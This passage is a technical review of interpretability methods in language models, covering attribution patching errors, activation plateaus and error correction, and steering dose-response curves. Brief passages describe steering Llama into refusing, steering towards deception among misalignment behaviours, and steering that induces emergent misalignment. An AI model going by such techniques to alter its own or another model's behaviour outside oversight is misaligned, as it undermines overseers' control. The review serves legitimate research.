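False negatives also arise when effects of opposite sign cancel. A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the straight-line approximation gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small.

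Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations by setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero and recomputing every estimate. They repeat this for each layer and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. The most prominent false negatives this recovered were three neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have failed for another reason, perhaps because two indirect effects cancelled each other.

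Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Confirming a component means actually patching it, which reveals false positives but not false negatives. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching in random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP* usually needed fewer still. The second correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. These tests evaluated how the methods ranked components, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes were.

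### Averaged gradients in circuit discovery

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used averaged gradients to find circuits, small subnetworks that account for a behaviour. They scored the 32,491 connections between components of GPT-2 Small, kept a few hundred and replaced the activations on all the others with those from a contrasting prompt. A circuit is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour after this replacement. They got the intermediate gradients by blending the token embeddings (the input vectors) of the two prompts and running the whole model on each blend, and found that five blends were enough.

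Across six tasks, circuits from averaged gradients were at least as faithful as circuits from a single gradient. The difference was largest for matching verbs to subjects, where single-gradient circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections were completely unfaithful. The single gradient had missed an essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer. On a task about identifying which of two people receives an object, both kinds of circuit recovered only about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from real patching recovered over 80%.

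*Beyond Patching* (2026) attributes the advantage to saturation, since a single gradient underestimates an effect where the curve is locally flat. Hanna and colleagues' comparison with real patching only partly supports this. The averaged scores correlated better with the real effects, but their errors were not consistently smaller, and they ranked the connections less accurately overall. They did better mainly among the top 50 or so connections.

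Averaging just the two endpoint gradients worked about as well on five of the six tasks. In the one-variable example, this average happens to be exact because the bend lies halfway between 0 and 2. If the input were 4 instead of 2, the real change would still be 1, but the average would predict 2. The average may still be good enough for choosing which connections to keep, because it avoids an estimate of zero even when it gets the size of the effect wrong.

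Averaging also lets researchers use measures whose slope is zero at the start, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched predictions have moved from the unpatched ones. The divergence is zero before any change and can't go lower, so it starts at a flat minimum, and a single gradient taken there gives every connection a score of zero.

More intermediate points do not always help. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the gradients to avoid flat regions, but its results worsened beyond five steps. The paper suggests that unstable gradients near one end of the path add noise.

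### Accuracy in current models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with the effects of real patches in models up to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For the five attention heads with the largest real effects, they measured the average error as a share of the range of effects. In Llama, this error was 20% on the task about two people and 53% on completing factual statements. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, it ranged from 7% to 69%. In GPT-2 Small, the head with the seventh-largest real effect ranked 27th by estimated effect.

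Errors also depend on what the researcher patches. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 4% for attention heads and 45% for the whole residual stream. For feed-forward neurons, it was 35% for patches before the activation function and 4% for patches after it, because the later patches don't pass through that nonlinear function.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curve's second derivative, which replaces the straight line with a parabola. On the two-people task in Llama, this reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the distance into five segments reduced it to 4%. In Pythia-410M, a single parabola raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%, because the patch was so large that the curvature at the start did not describe the rest of the curve. Using five segments reduced the error to 18%.

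The curvature is hard to trace to one part of the network. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the bend of a neuron's activation function and the curvature of the output with respect to that neuron. Researchers had also suspected that LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, was a cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without LayerNorm and found that attribution patching was no more accurate in the retrained version.

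Some of the reported error may not come from curvature. Integrating the gradient along one head's own path should give a result that approaches that head's real patching effect as the number of points grows. But in Pythia-410M, the error on the two-people task was 17% with ten points and 18% with 35. On factual statements in Gemma 2 2B, the ten-point integral and the five-segment parabola both had an error of 41%. When two methods that should converge on the right answer give the same wrong one, the most likely cause is a mismatch between what they estimate and what the reference experiment measured. The largest errors may therefore overstate how much error comes from assuming a straight line.

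Estimates for single neurons look much better. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched every feed-forward neuron in selected layers. In Gemma 2 9B, the summed errors were 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects. In Qwen 3 32B, plain attribution patching met a 2% error target on two tasks. To meet it on the third, it needed real patches for 16 of the 25,600 neurons in each layer. Errors on a given prompt tended to be in the same direction, so it helped to measure 64 neurons exactly and shift the untested estimates by the median error among those 64. In Gemma, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

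Attribution patching can still get the sign of an effect wrong when its average error is small. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. In one, the estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.95. In the other, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction named in an instruction would have the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

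A curve that rises and then falls can produce such an error. In the solvable model of the previous section, the token with M = 1 starts at a probability of 0.05, beside tokens with M = 2 and M = 0 that start at 0.05 and 0.90. Its probability has an initial slope of 0.0425, so a straight line predicts a gain of 17 percentage points at α = 4, but the probability actually falls by 3 points.

### The price of intermediate doses

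The cost of intermediate doses depends on whether components move separately or together. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which gives these approximate costs for one pair of prompts:

| Method | Passes through the model | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1,024 forward | Exact effect of each patch |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Straight-line estimate of each effect |
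| Averaged gradient, each head moved separately, 10 points | 10,240 forward and backward | Close approximation to each effect |
| Averaged gradient, all inputs moved together, 5 points | 5 forward and backward, plus the two original runs | Each component's share of the joint change |

Moving heads separately makes little sense if the researcher wants only the size of each effect, because a real patch gives the exact answer in one forward pass. On Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues found that integrating over eight points for just 256 neurons took about 147 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 took between 53 and 125 seconds. Intermediate doses for a single component are worth running when the researcher wants to know the shape of the curve.

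Moving all components together takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the effect of patching each one alone. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁ and none to x₂. But patching either variable alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A component can therefore get a score of zero when all components move together and still have a large patching effect.

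### Activations between two prompts

An ordinary patch inserts a value that the model computed on a real prompt, although it combines that value with activations from another prompt. Intermediate points don't come from any real prompt. For example, no token has an embedding halfway between those of "Barcelona" and "Beijing", so the model never receives such a vector in normal use. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a rival method, which mixes features of two inputs, might produce artefacts because some mixtures look unlike anything in training. Blended embeddings could cause the same problem.

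The unnatural points in the middle of the path don't affect the total when one component moves alone, because the integral must equal the difference in output between the two endpoints. But when many components move together, those points determine how the total is divided among them. In the min example, suppose x₁ moves from 0 to 1 first and x₂ then moves from 0 to 3. The output changes only during the second move, so the whole change is attributed to x₂, whereas on the straight line it is all attributed to x₁.

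Averaging the two endpoint gradients uses only activations from real prompts, but it fails when the curve is flat at both ends. If an attention score falls from 6 to −6, the weight drops by 0.995, but the slope at both endpoints is 0.0025, which gives an estimated drop of only 0.03. Finding where the weight changes requires testing activations between the endpoints. Such curves may be common, since real activations in several language models each lie in their own flat region.

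## Activation plateaus in GPT-2 and six later models

In the solvable model, the log-odds between two tokens change as soon as α differs from zero. If the layers after the steered one dampen small changes, the effect stays close to zero up to some strength and then rises steeply. Researchers call such a flat region around an activation a plateau. A sweep that stops inside a plateau would suggest that the steering vector has no effect, although a slightly stronger intervention might change the model's output completely.

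### Rotating an activation in GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus in GPT-2 Small by changing the residual stream just before the second of its twelve layers. They used ten-token prompts of web text and changed only the last position. In one version of the experiment they rotated the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its norm constant. If a is the activation and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1, the rotated activation is

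a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · u

where |a| is the norm of a. The angle θ takes the place of the steering strength. At 0° the activation is unchanged, and at 180° it has become −a.

At each angle, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new predictions and its original ones. Around real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they instead inserted random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and rotated those in the same way, the divergence rose immediately. This comparison is essential because the divergence would look flat near 0° in any network. The distance between late-layer activations, which normally grows in proportion to the size of a small change, showed the same contrast.

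In a random direction, the 40° plateau extends nearly as far as the activation of an unrelated prompt. Rotating a vector by 40° moves it by 2 sin 20°, or about 0.68, times its norm. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report a typical norm of 56 at the same place in the same model, so the rotation covers a distance of about 38. They measured an average distance of about 40 between two real activations there, while Heimersheim and Mendel measured about 50.

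Random vectors are a weak baseline because the network never receives anything like them, so Giglemiani and colleagues tried more realistic activations. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of directions called latents, and built synthetic activations by swapping each latent for a similar one. The best version also copied the angles between the latents. These activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. Either the latents must combine in ways that this method didn't reproduce, or they are not quite the parts that GPT-2 uses.

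### Two explanations for the flat region

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory that networks correct errors in their own activations, which would produce plateaus as a side effect. Many researchers think that networks use superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions, each as a direction. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature produces small false readings on the others. On this theory, if the network also computes with features stored in this way, it must keep removing this interference or the errors will build up.

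Their rough figures are 100 active features out of 20,000. A random push spreads over many features. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a push of length 38 in a uniformly random direction typically changes the activation's component along any one fixed direction by only 38/√768, or about 1.4. If each feature must pass a threshold before later layers respond, even a long random push can have almost no effect.

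Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory, objected in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that the results would follow from two weaker assumptions, neither of which requires superposition. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text. Many similar inputs require similar predictions but produce slightly different activations, so a model that performs well can't be very sensitive to small differences around real activations. Training doesn't encourage this stability far from ordinary text. The second assumption is that the model reads information along particular directions. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to these, so a random push changes little.

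Heimersheim agreed that the experiments don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that correct behaviour does not explain how the network becomes insensitive to small changes. The final conversion of activations into probabilities did not seem to be responsible, because the difference between real and random vectors disappeared for changes at the twelfth layer instead of the second. Something in the layers between has to shrink small changes, and Heimersheim suggested that neurons with thresholds might do it. The two arguments can both be right, since Chan's explains why training would favour plateaus and Heimersheim's is about the mechanism that produces them.

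### The doubtful result on sensitive directions

In the same report, Heimersheim and Mendel moved a real activation either towards another real activation or towards a random vector with matched mean and covariance. The output changed earlier when they moved towards the real activation. They reasoned that the difference between two real activations involves only a few hundred features, so moving along it crosses the thresholds sooner than a change spread over thousands.

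Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so moving along it also subtracts x. They replaced it with y₁ − y₂, the difference between two vectors unrelated to x, and added it at layer 6 for about two million tokens of web text. These directions had a weaker effect on average, and the difference between real and random vectors nearly disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in the result on directions.

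The correction applies most directly to pushes in a straight line, which Lee and Heimersheim used. In a rotation, only the part of the direction perpendicular to x matters, so subtracting x from the target does not change the path. A rotation by θ also weakens the original activation by the same factor, cos θ, whatever the direction. The flaw therefore doesn't obviously explain why real targets also had an earlier effect in the rotation experiments.

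Lee and Heimersheim's curves still began with a plateau, so their correction did not undermine the main finding. However, uniformly random directions had less effect than differences between random vectors with the covariance of real activations. A steering vector that outperforms only uniformly random directions may do so because it lies along directions in which activations vary most.

### One boundary between two prompts

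Blending one real activation into another shows what lies beyond the edge of a plateau. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They blended the two activations after the first layer in 50 even steps and measured how far the last layer's output moved from its starting point. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Across the blend, the output of a small Qwen 2 model stayed nearly constant, changed steeply near the middle and then stayed nearly constant again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

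Prompt pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share one stable region, while dissimilar prompts occupy different regions separated by a boundary. Each curve shows the output's movement as a share of the total, so a straight line means only that the change was evenly spread. The distinction between similar and dissimilar pairs was less clear in larger Qwen 2 models, perhaps because they make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

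They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The steepest part of the curve became steeper as models grew, in both the OLMo and the Qwen 2 families, and as training progressed. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so plateaus are something that a network learns and not a by-product of the architecture. Janiak and colleagues took the maximum slope of each curve before finding the median. A steeper median therefore can't come merely from many boundaries lining up at the same point on the path. (These are dense models, so even the steepest boundary is a continuous change.)

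The regions are much larger than the pieces of the space within which every neuron stays on the same side of its threshold. Many networks are linear, or nearly so, within each piece. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of the smallest Qwen 2 model had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. This undercounts the crossings, since it covers only one layer and misses gates that switched and switched back. Yet the output usually changed sharply only once. Counting the neurons that switch on or off therefore does not show how many distinct behaviours lie along a steering sweep.

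### How feed-forward layers build a plateau

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, traced the plateaus to the feed-forward layers. The experimenters again followed a path between two prompts with different last words, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They froze one type of layer at a time by replacing its outputs with their averages over the whole path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the feed-forward layers removed the plateaus completely, so the output changed steadily along the path.

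The test may understate the role of attention, because only the last token varied along the path while the earlier positions it could attend to stayed the same. Steering usually changes many positions at once, so more of attention's inputs change. Normalisation seems to matter little, because a version of GPT-2 retrained to work without LayerNorm produced almost identical plateaus.

Each feed-forward layer contributes a little to the boundary. In layer after layer, the output was most sensitive to small changes in the input at the same part of the path. These peaks roughly multiply across layers, so if every layer stretched differences 10% more at the boundary than elsewhere, 30 layers would stretch them about 17 times as much. Points on either side move away from the boundary towards one of the two endpoints, and later layers push them further the same way. The neurons' switching points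 were also denser around the boundary.

Compounding also explains why the position of the intervention matters. Plateaus were flatter and boundaries sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. For the same number of layers in between, earlier layers had a somewhat stronger effect than later ones. A vector added in the middle of a network should therefore produce a less pronounced plateau than the same vector added in an early layer.

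### Steering from one region to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied these regions in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle of constant norm, passed the circle through a few layers and measured how far the output moved per degree. The output moved slowly around real activations, and its speed peaked about 90° away on either side. They also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers.

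In the newer models, synthetic activations with the mean and covariance of real ones also lay in slow regions, whereas similar vectors in GPT-2 Small had shown no plateau. The two studies measured different things, as one followed the change through a few middle layers and the other through almost the entire network. Real and synthetic activations in the newer models differed only in what lay between two activations of the same kind. A peak in speed separated two real activations, while two synthetic ones usually shared a single slow region. A classifier using only the height of this peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

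This suggests that steering works by moving an activation across a boundary. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two slow regions along a direction for refusing requests, one containing activations from refusals and the other activations from ordinary answers. Moving the activation at the first token of a reply into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

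They tested the idea more quantitatively by steering Llama from English to Chinese. If steering works by moving the activation into the right region, a fixed strength will sometimes undershoot it and sometimes overshoot it. They therefore chose a separate strength for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. For comparison, they tuned a single fixed strength on 1,000 other activations.

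| Method | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Strength chosen by region | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Choosing the strength by region helped, especially on text unlike the tuning set, but most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from finding a better fixed strength. The remaining gap to the last row shows that the slowest point of the region is often not the most effective strength, so the regions explain only part of the response to steering.

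### The decay of an injected vector

Researchers can also follow the push itself. Without any reaction from later layers, a vector added to the residual stream would stay there unchanged. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an injected concept vector v and subtracted one residual stream from the other at every layer. The part of the difference that lay along v,

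(h_injected − h_baseline) · v / |v|,

decayed exponentially over the following layers. The cosine similarity between the two residual streams, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, also returned towards 1.

The decay along v is more informative than the recovery in cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can recover even if nothing removes the push, because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. A perpendicular push of length 5 gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 when the residual stream has length 10 and 0.99 when it has length 40. A shrinking component along v means that later layers wrote something in the opposite direction.

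Even so, the perturbation can disappear from its original direction without losing its effect. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. A prediction read from the residual stream was right 28% of the time at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance, and 72% of the time by layer 20. Information about the injection had therefore reached the position where the model answers while the residual stream was recovering, which measuring only how much of v remains would not detect.

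One source of opposing output is that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21%. Attention and feed-forward layers produced it together.

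This mechanism differs from the one behind the plateaus, since GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks the opposition between neighbouring layers. The correction also grew approximately in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. If a layer cancels a fixed share of each push, weak and strong pushes shrink by the same factor, so the dose-response line becomes less steep but stays straight. For example, removing 10% at each of 20 layers leaves 12% of any push. A plateau requires later layers to shrink weak pushes by a larger factor than strong ones.

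### Measuring where a plateau ends

If error correction protects features from interference, the edge of the plateau should depend on whether the push is along one feature or a mixture of features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the network should respond more readily to a single feature, because a mixture looks more like noise. Comparing a feature with its mixtures avoids part of the earlier problem of choosing a fair random baseline.

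They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. The prompts were 30 short pieces of web text, and each curve is the median over all of them. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the curve passes a threshold. For a pair of directions, the threshold is

T = 0.5 × the smaller of the two maximum responses,

where each maximum comes from rotating along one direction alone. Both single directions are then certain to reach it. They had first tried one threshold for all pairs, but some directions were up to 70 times as responsive as others by one measure. The least responsive never reached a common threshold, and the most responsive crossed it almost immediately.

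The candidate feature directions included 33 contrastive vectors, each the average difference in activations between prompts that differ in one respect. These vectors covered 14 concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 pairs of vectors that were nearly perpendicular. They also tested SAE latents and directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for the perturbations that most change later activations.

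Preliminary experiments had shown that contrastive directions break the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions, while SAE directions break it at about the same angles as random ones. In Qwen 3 1.7B, rotating about 20° from English towards Mandarin produced the most Mandarin text, about 80% of tokens, and this angle was close to where the internal response peaked. But a highly sensitive direction isn't necessarily special, since some neighbouring directions may be even more sensitive. The new test compares the two pure directions in a pair with the directions between them to see whether the pure ones stand out.

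### The superellipse test

To mix two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, the experimenters rotated the activation towards

cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second and 45° an even mixture. They assumed that the response depends on the components of the push in the following way:

response = F(w₁|c₁|^p + w₂|c₂|^p)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the push along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities to those directions, and F is any function that maps the sum to the response. The exponent p determines how the two components combine.

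After a rotation by θ, the components are |a| sin θ cos φ and |a| sin θ sin φ. The plateau breaks when the weighted sum reaches a fixed level. Rotating along each direction alone gives the angles θ₁ and θ₂, which fix the two weights. Substituting them cancels the norm and the unknown level, and leaves

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. When each axis is scaled by its own breaking angle, p = 2 gives a circle, and a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone. As p increases, the curve bulges towards a square. In the limit, the two directions have independent thresholds, and the plateau breaks only when one component reaches its threshold.

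For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, the equation reduces to

sin θ (mixture) / sin θ (single) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.4, the ratio is 1.06, so the sine of the angle at which the mixture leaves the plateau is about 6% larger than for either direction alone. If each direction left the plateau at 20°, the mixture would leave it at about 21.2°. With independent thresholds, the ratio would be 1.41 and the mixture would leave the plateau at 28.9°.

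In Gemma 2 9B, the wealth and gender directions gave an exponent of 2.40. Across all pairs in that model, the candidate features had exponents above 2, while the controls had exponents close to 2. The last column converts each median into the extra distance for an even mixture.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
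| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

(Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.)

The most demanding control uses directions built from random pairs of prompts. Each direction averages 30 differences between real activations, as a contrastive direction does, but the paired prompts have no concept in common. An exponent near 2 for these directions means that averaging such differences is not enough to produce the effect.

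Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. The result held when the experimenters changed the layer, token position, text source or response measure, when they added the vectors instead of rotating, and when they halved or doubled the threshold. Across these variations, the median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. Gemma is a useful addition because Janiak and colleagues had named it as the only family in which they did not see the usual stable regions.

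For a single pair, the extra distance of 3% to 5% is not much larger than the typical error of the fitted curves, which was at most 2%. The evidence for the effect is that it appeared consistently across hundreds of pairs and not in the controls. A second test also supports it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

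An effect that is small for two directions could be substantial for many. If the same equation held for 100 equally sensitive perpendicular directions, an even mixture of them would have to go 100^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as one alone. With p = 2.3, that is 35% further. Interference in a real network would be spread over many features, so even a modest exponent could provide useful protection.

### Error correction and its rivals

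Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the method can recognise error correction by applying it to a small network with known features. The network removes noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons for 4,096 to 16,384 features. Its activation function, the cube of a hyperbolic tangent, maps small inputs to nearly zero. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions. In one version, the plateau ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture of two features, and 5.9 along a random direction.

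Directions that only approximated the true features gave lower exponents. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. The 2.3 in language models may therefore underestimate the exponent for the features the models really use. This is plausible, but the small network tolerates noise because its designers chose an activation function for that purpose. The network's results show that this kind of error correction raises the exponent, but they don't rule out other causes.

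Error correction in superposition needs an exponent p above 2. With p = 2, the response is a quadratic function of the push, and such a function has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions. It therefore can't favour more features than there are dimensions over all their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

An exponent above 2 does not imply that a model has more features than dimensions, because a network with fewer features than dimensions, each with its own threshold, would also have one. The experiments tested 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, far too few to show that the model has more features than dimensions. Chan's 2024 objection therefore still applies to superposition. It is harder to apply to the exponents, because correct behaviour on ordinary text does not by itself imply that a mixture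 of two concepts should need a stronger push than either concept alone.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss other explanations. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness that networks learn in training, unrelated to interference between features. Real activations may also lie on a curved surface within the larger space, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to it. That correction would not depend on a fixed set of feature directions. Either account could explain the plateaus, but the difference between contrastive directions and the controls would still need an explanation.

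The response formula uses the size of each component and ignores its sign, so it assumes that a push from male to female has the same effect on later layers as an equal push from female to male. The mixtures ran only from one positive direction to the other, so the formula's fit to them does not test this assumption. A distance between activations also does not show which way behaviour changed.

A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features without labelled prompts by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. The directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.

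## Fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and the fall at high strength

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) measured behaviour rather than the activations measured in the plateau experiments. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and used GPT-4.1 to score the replies. At low strengths, the behaviours became more pronounced as the strength increased, much as the solvable model predicts. At higher strengths, the behaviours weakened and the text became incoherent.

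### The sweep

The behaviours belong to five categories: persona archetypes such as vegans and pirates, personality traits such as neuroticism, misalignment behaviours such as deception, style cues such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak used five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. Their steering vector was the average difference between the layer 15 activations for the two sets of prompts, and they added it at the same layer with strengths from 1 to 20.

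GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 on the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, using a separate request for each score. The trait score followed an inverted U, peaking at low to moderate strengths. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when a prompt told the model which persona to adopt.

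The sweep has no negative strengths, so it can't show how much of each effect depends on the sign. Bas and Novak also don't describe a control with random vectors, which might have damaged coherence just as much.

If the vectors kept their original length, strength 20 moved an activation by twenty times the average gap between activations on the two sets of prompts. Most of the sweep would then use shifts far larger than natural ones, and part of the initial rise would occur below the first strength tested.

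### Differences between behaviours

In the sweep, persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. But the order is different in a second comparison in the same paper, where average trait scores under steering were 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misalignment behaviours, 67.1 for persona archetypes and 51.4 for public figures. The two results can't describe the same set of strengths, because an average of 90.8 over the whole sweep would mean that the score for personality traits barely declined.

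The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and only the poor result for public figures appears in both comparisons. Prompting the same model to imitate those figures gave 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. That is plausible for public figures, but it is hard to generalize because the results for the other categories conflict.

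They also tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples predicts a better result. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and average trait score was −0.045. With so few behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one remains possible. The paper also defines separation inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the examples' trait scores. Under the first definition, a larger separation means a longer vector, which changes the activations more at the same α. The trait score may then peak at a lower α, and the average could be poor even if the vector's direction were good.

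More training data raised the range of usable strengths. The paper plots a sweep of strengths from 1 to 10 for the vegan persona. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. Steering improved as the dataset grew, even though the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank.

Noise in the averages could explain both observations. Suppose the true difference has length 1, and averaging over 10 examples adds perpendicular noise that also has length 1. With 100 examples, the noise shrinks to 0.32 and the total length of the averaged vector falls from 1.41 to 1.05. At α = 5, both vectors push the activation 5 units along the concept, but the 10-example vector also pushes it 5 units in an irrelevant direction, compared with 1.6 units for the 100-example vector.

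### How a sigmoid becomes an inverted U

In the solvable model, the probability of the target concept never falls. A judged trait score can fall anyway, because a reply has to be readable before it can display a trait. Suppose a reply contains the concept with probability s and is readable with probability c, independently of each other, where

s = 1/(1 + e^(3 − α)) and c = 1/(1 + e^(α − 7)),

and suppose the judge gives credit only when both conditions hold.

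| α | Concept present | Readable | Both | Both, if text breaks down two units earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

As strength increases, the concept becomes steadily more common and the text steadily less readable, but the product of the two measures rises and then falls. In the last column, the product has a lower peak and reaches it at a lower strength, although the curve for the concept is unchanged. A behaviour with a low, early peak may therefore have a vector that damages the text at lower strengths, and the model may still represent that behaviour as clearly as any other.

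The choice of judge affects the curve's shape for the same reason. Taimeskhanov and colleagues got mostly sigmoidal curves with a lenient judge, which could give credit for nonsense. A judge that scores whether a reply's content shows the trait would give the same text a low score.

The concept can also lose probability to unrelated tokens. If later layers transform the vector so that it boosts punctuation most, the probability of words that express the trait rises and then falls as strength increases, as it does for any token with an intermediate M in the solvable model.

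In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give examples of such output. They steered Qwen 3.5 27B with vectors derived from a copy they had finetuned to write insecure code. At strength 3, one reply began with the same formatting marker four times. At strength 5, the reply to the same prompt began with a line break and end-of-text markers. If steering raised the probability of an end marker to 20% at every position, replies would average only four tokens before stopping.

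Scoring the trait only in coherent replies would remove some of the effect of broken text. But the replies that stay coherent at high strength may be those that steering affected least, so the curve could still bend downwards for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Coherence on a coarse grid

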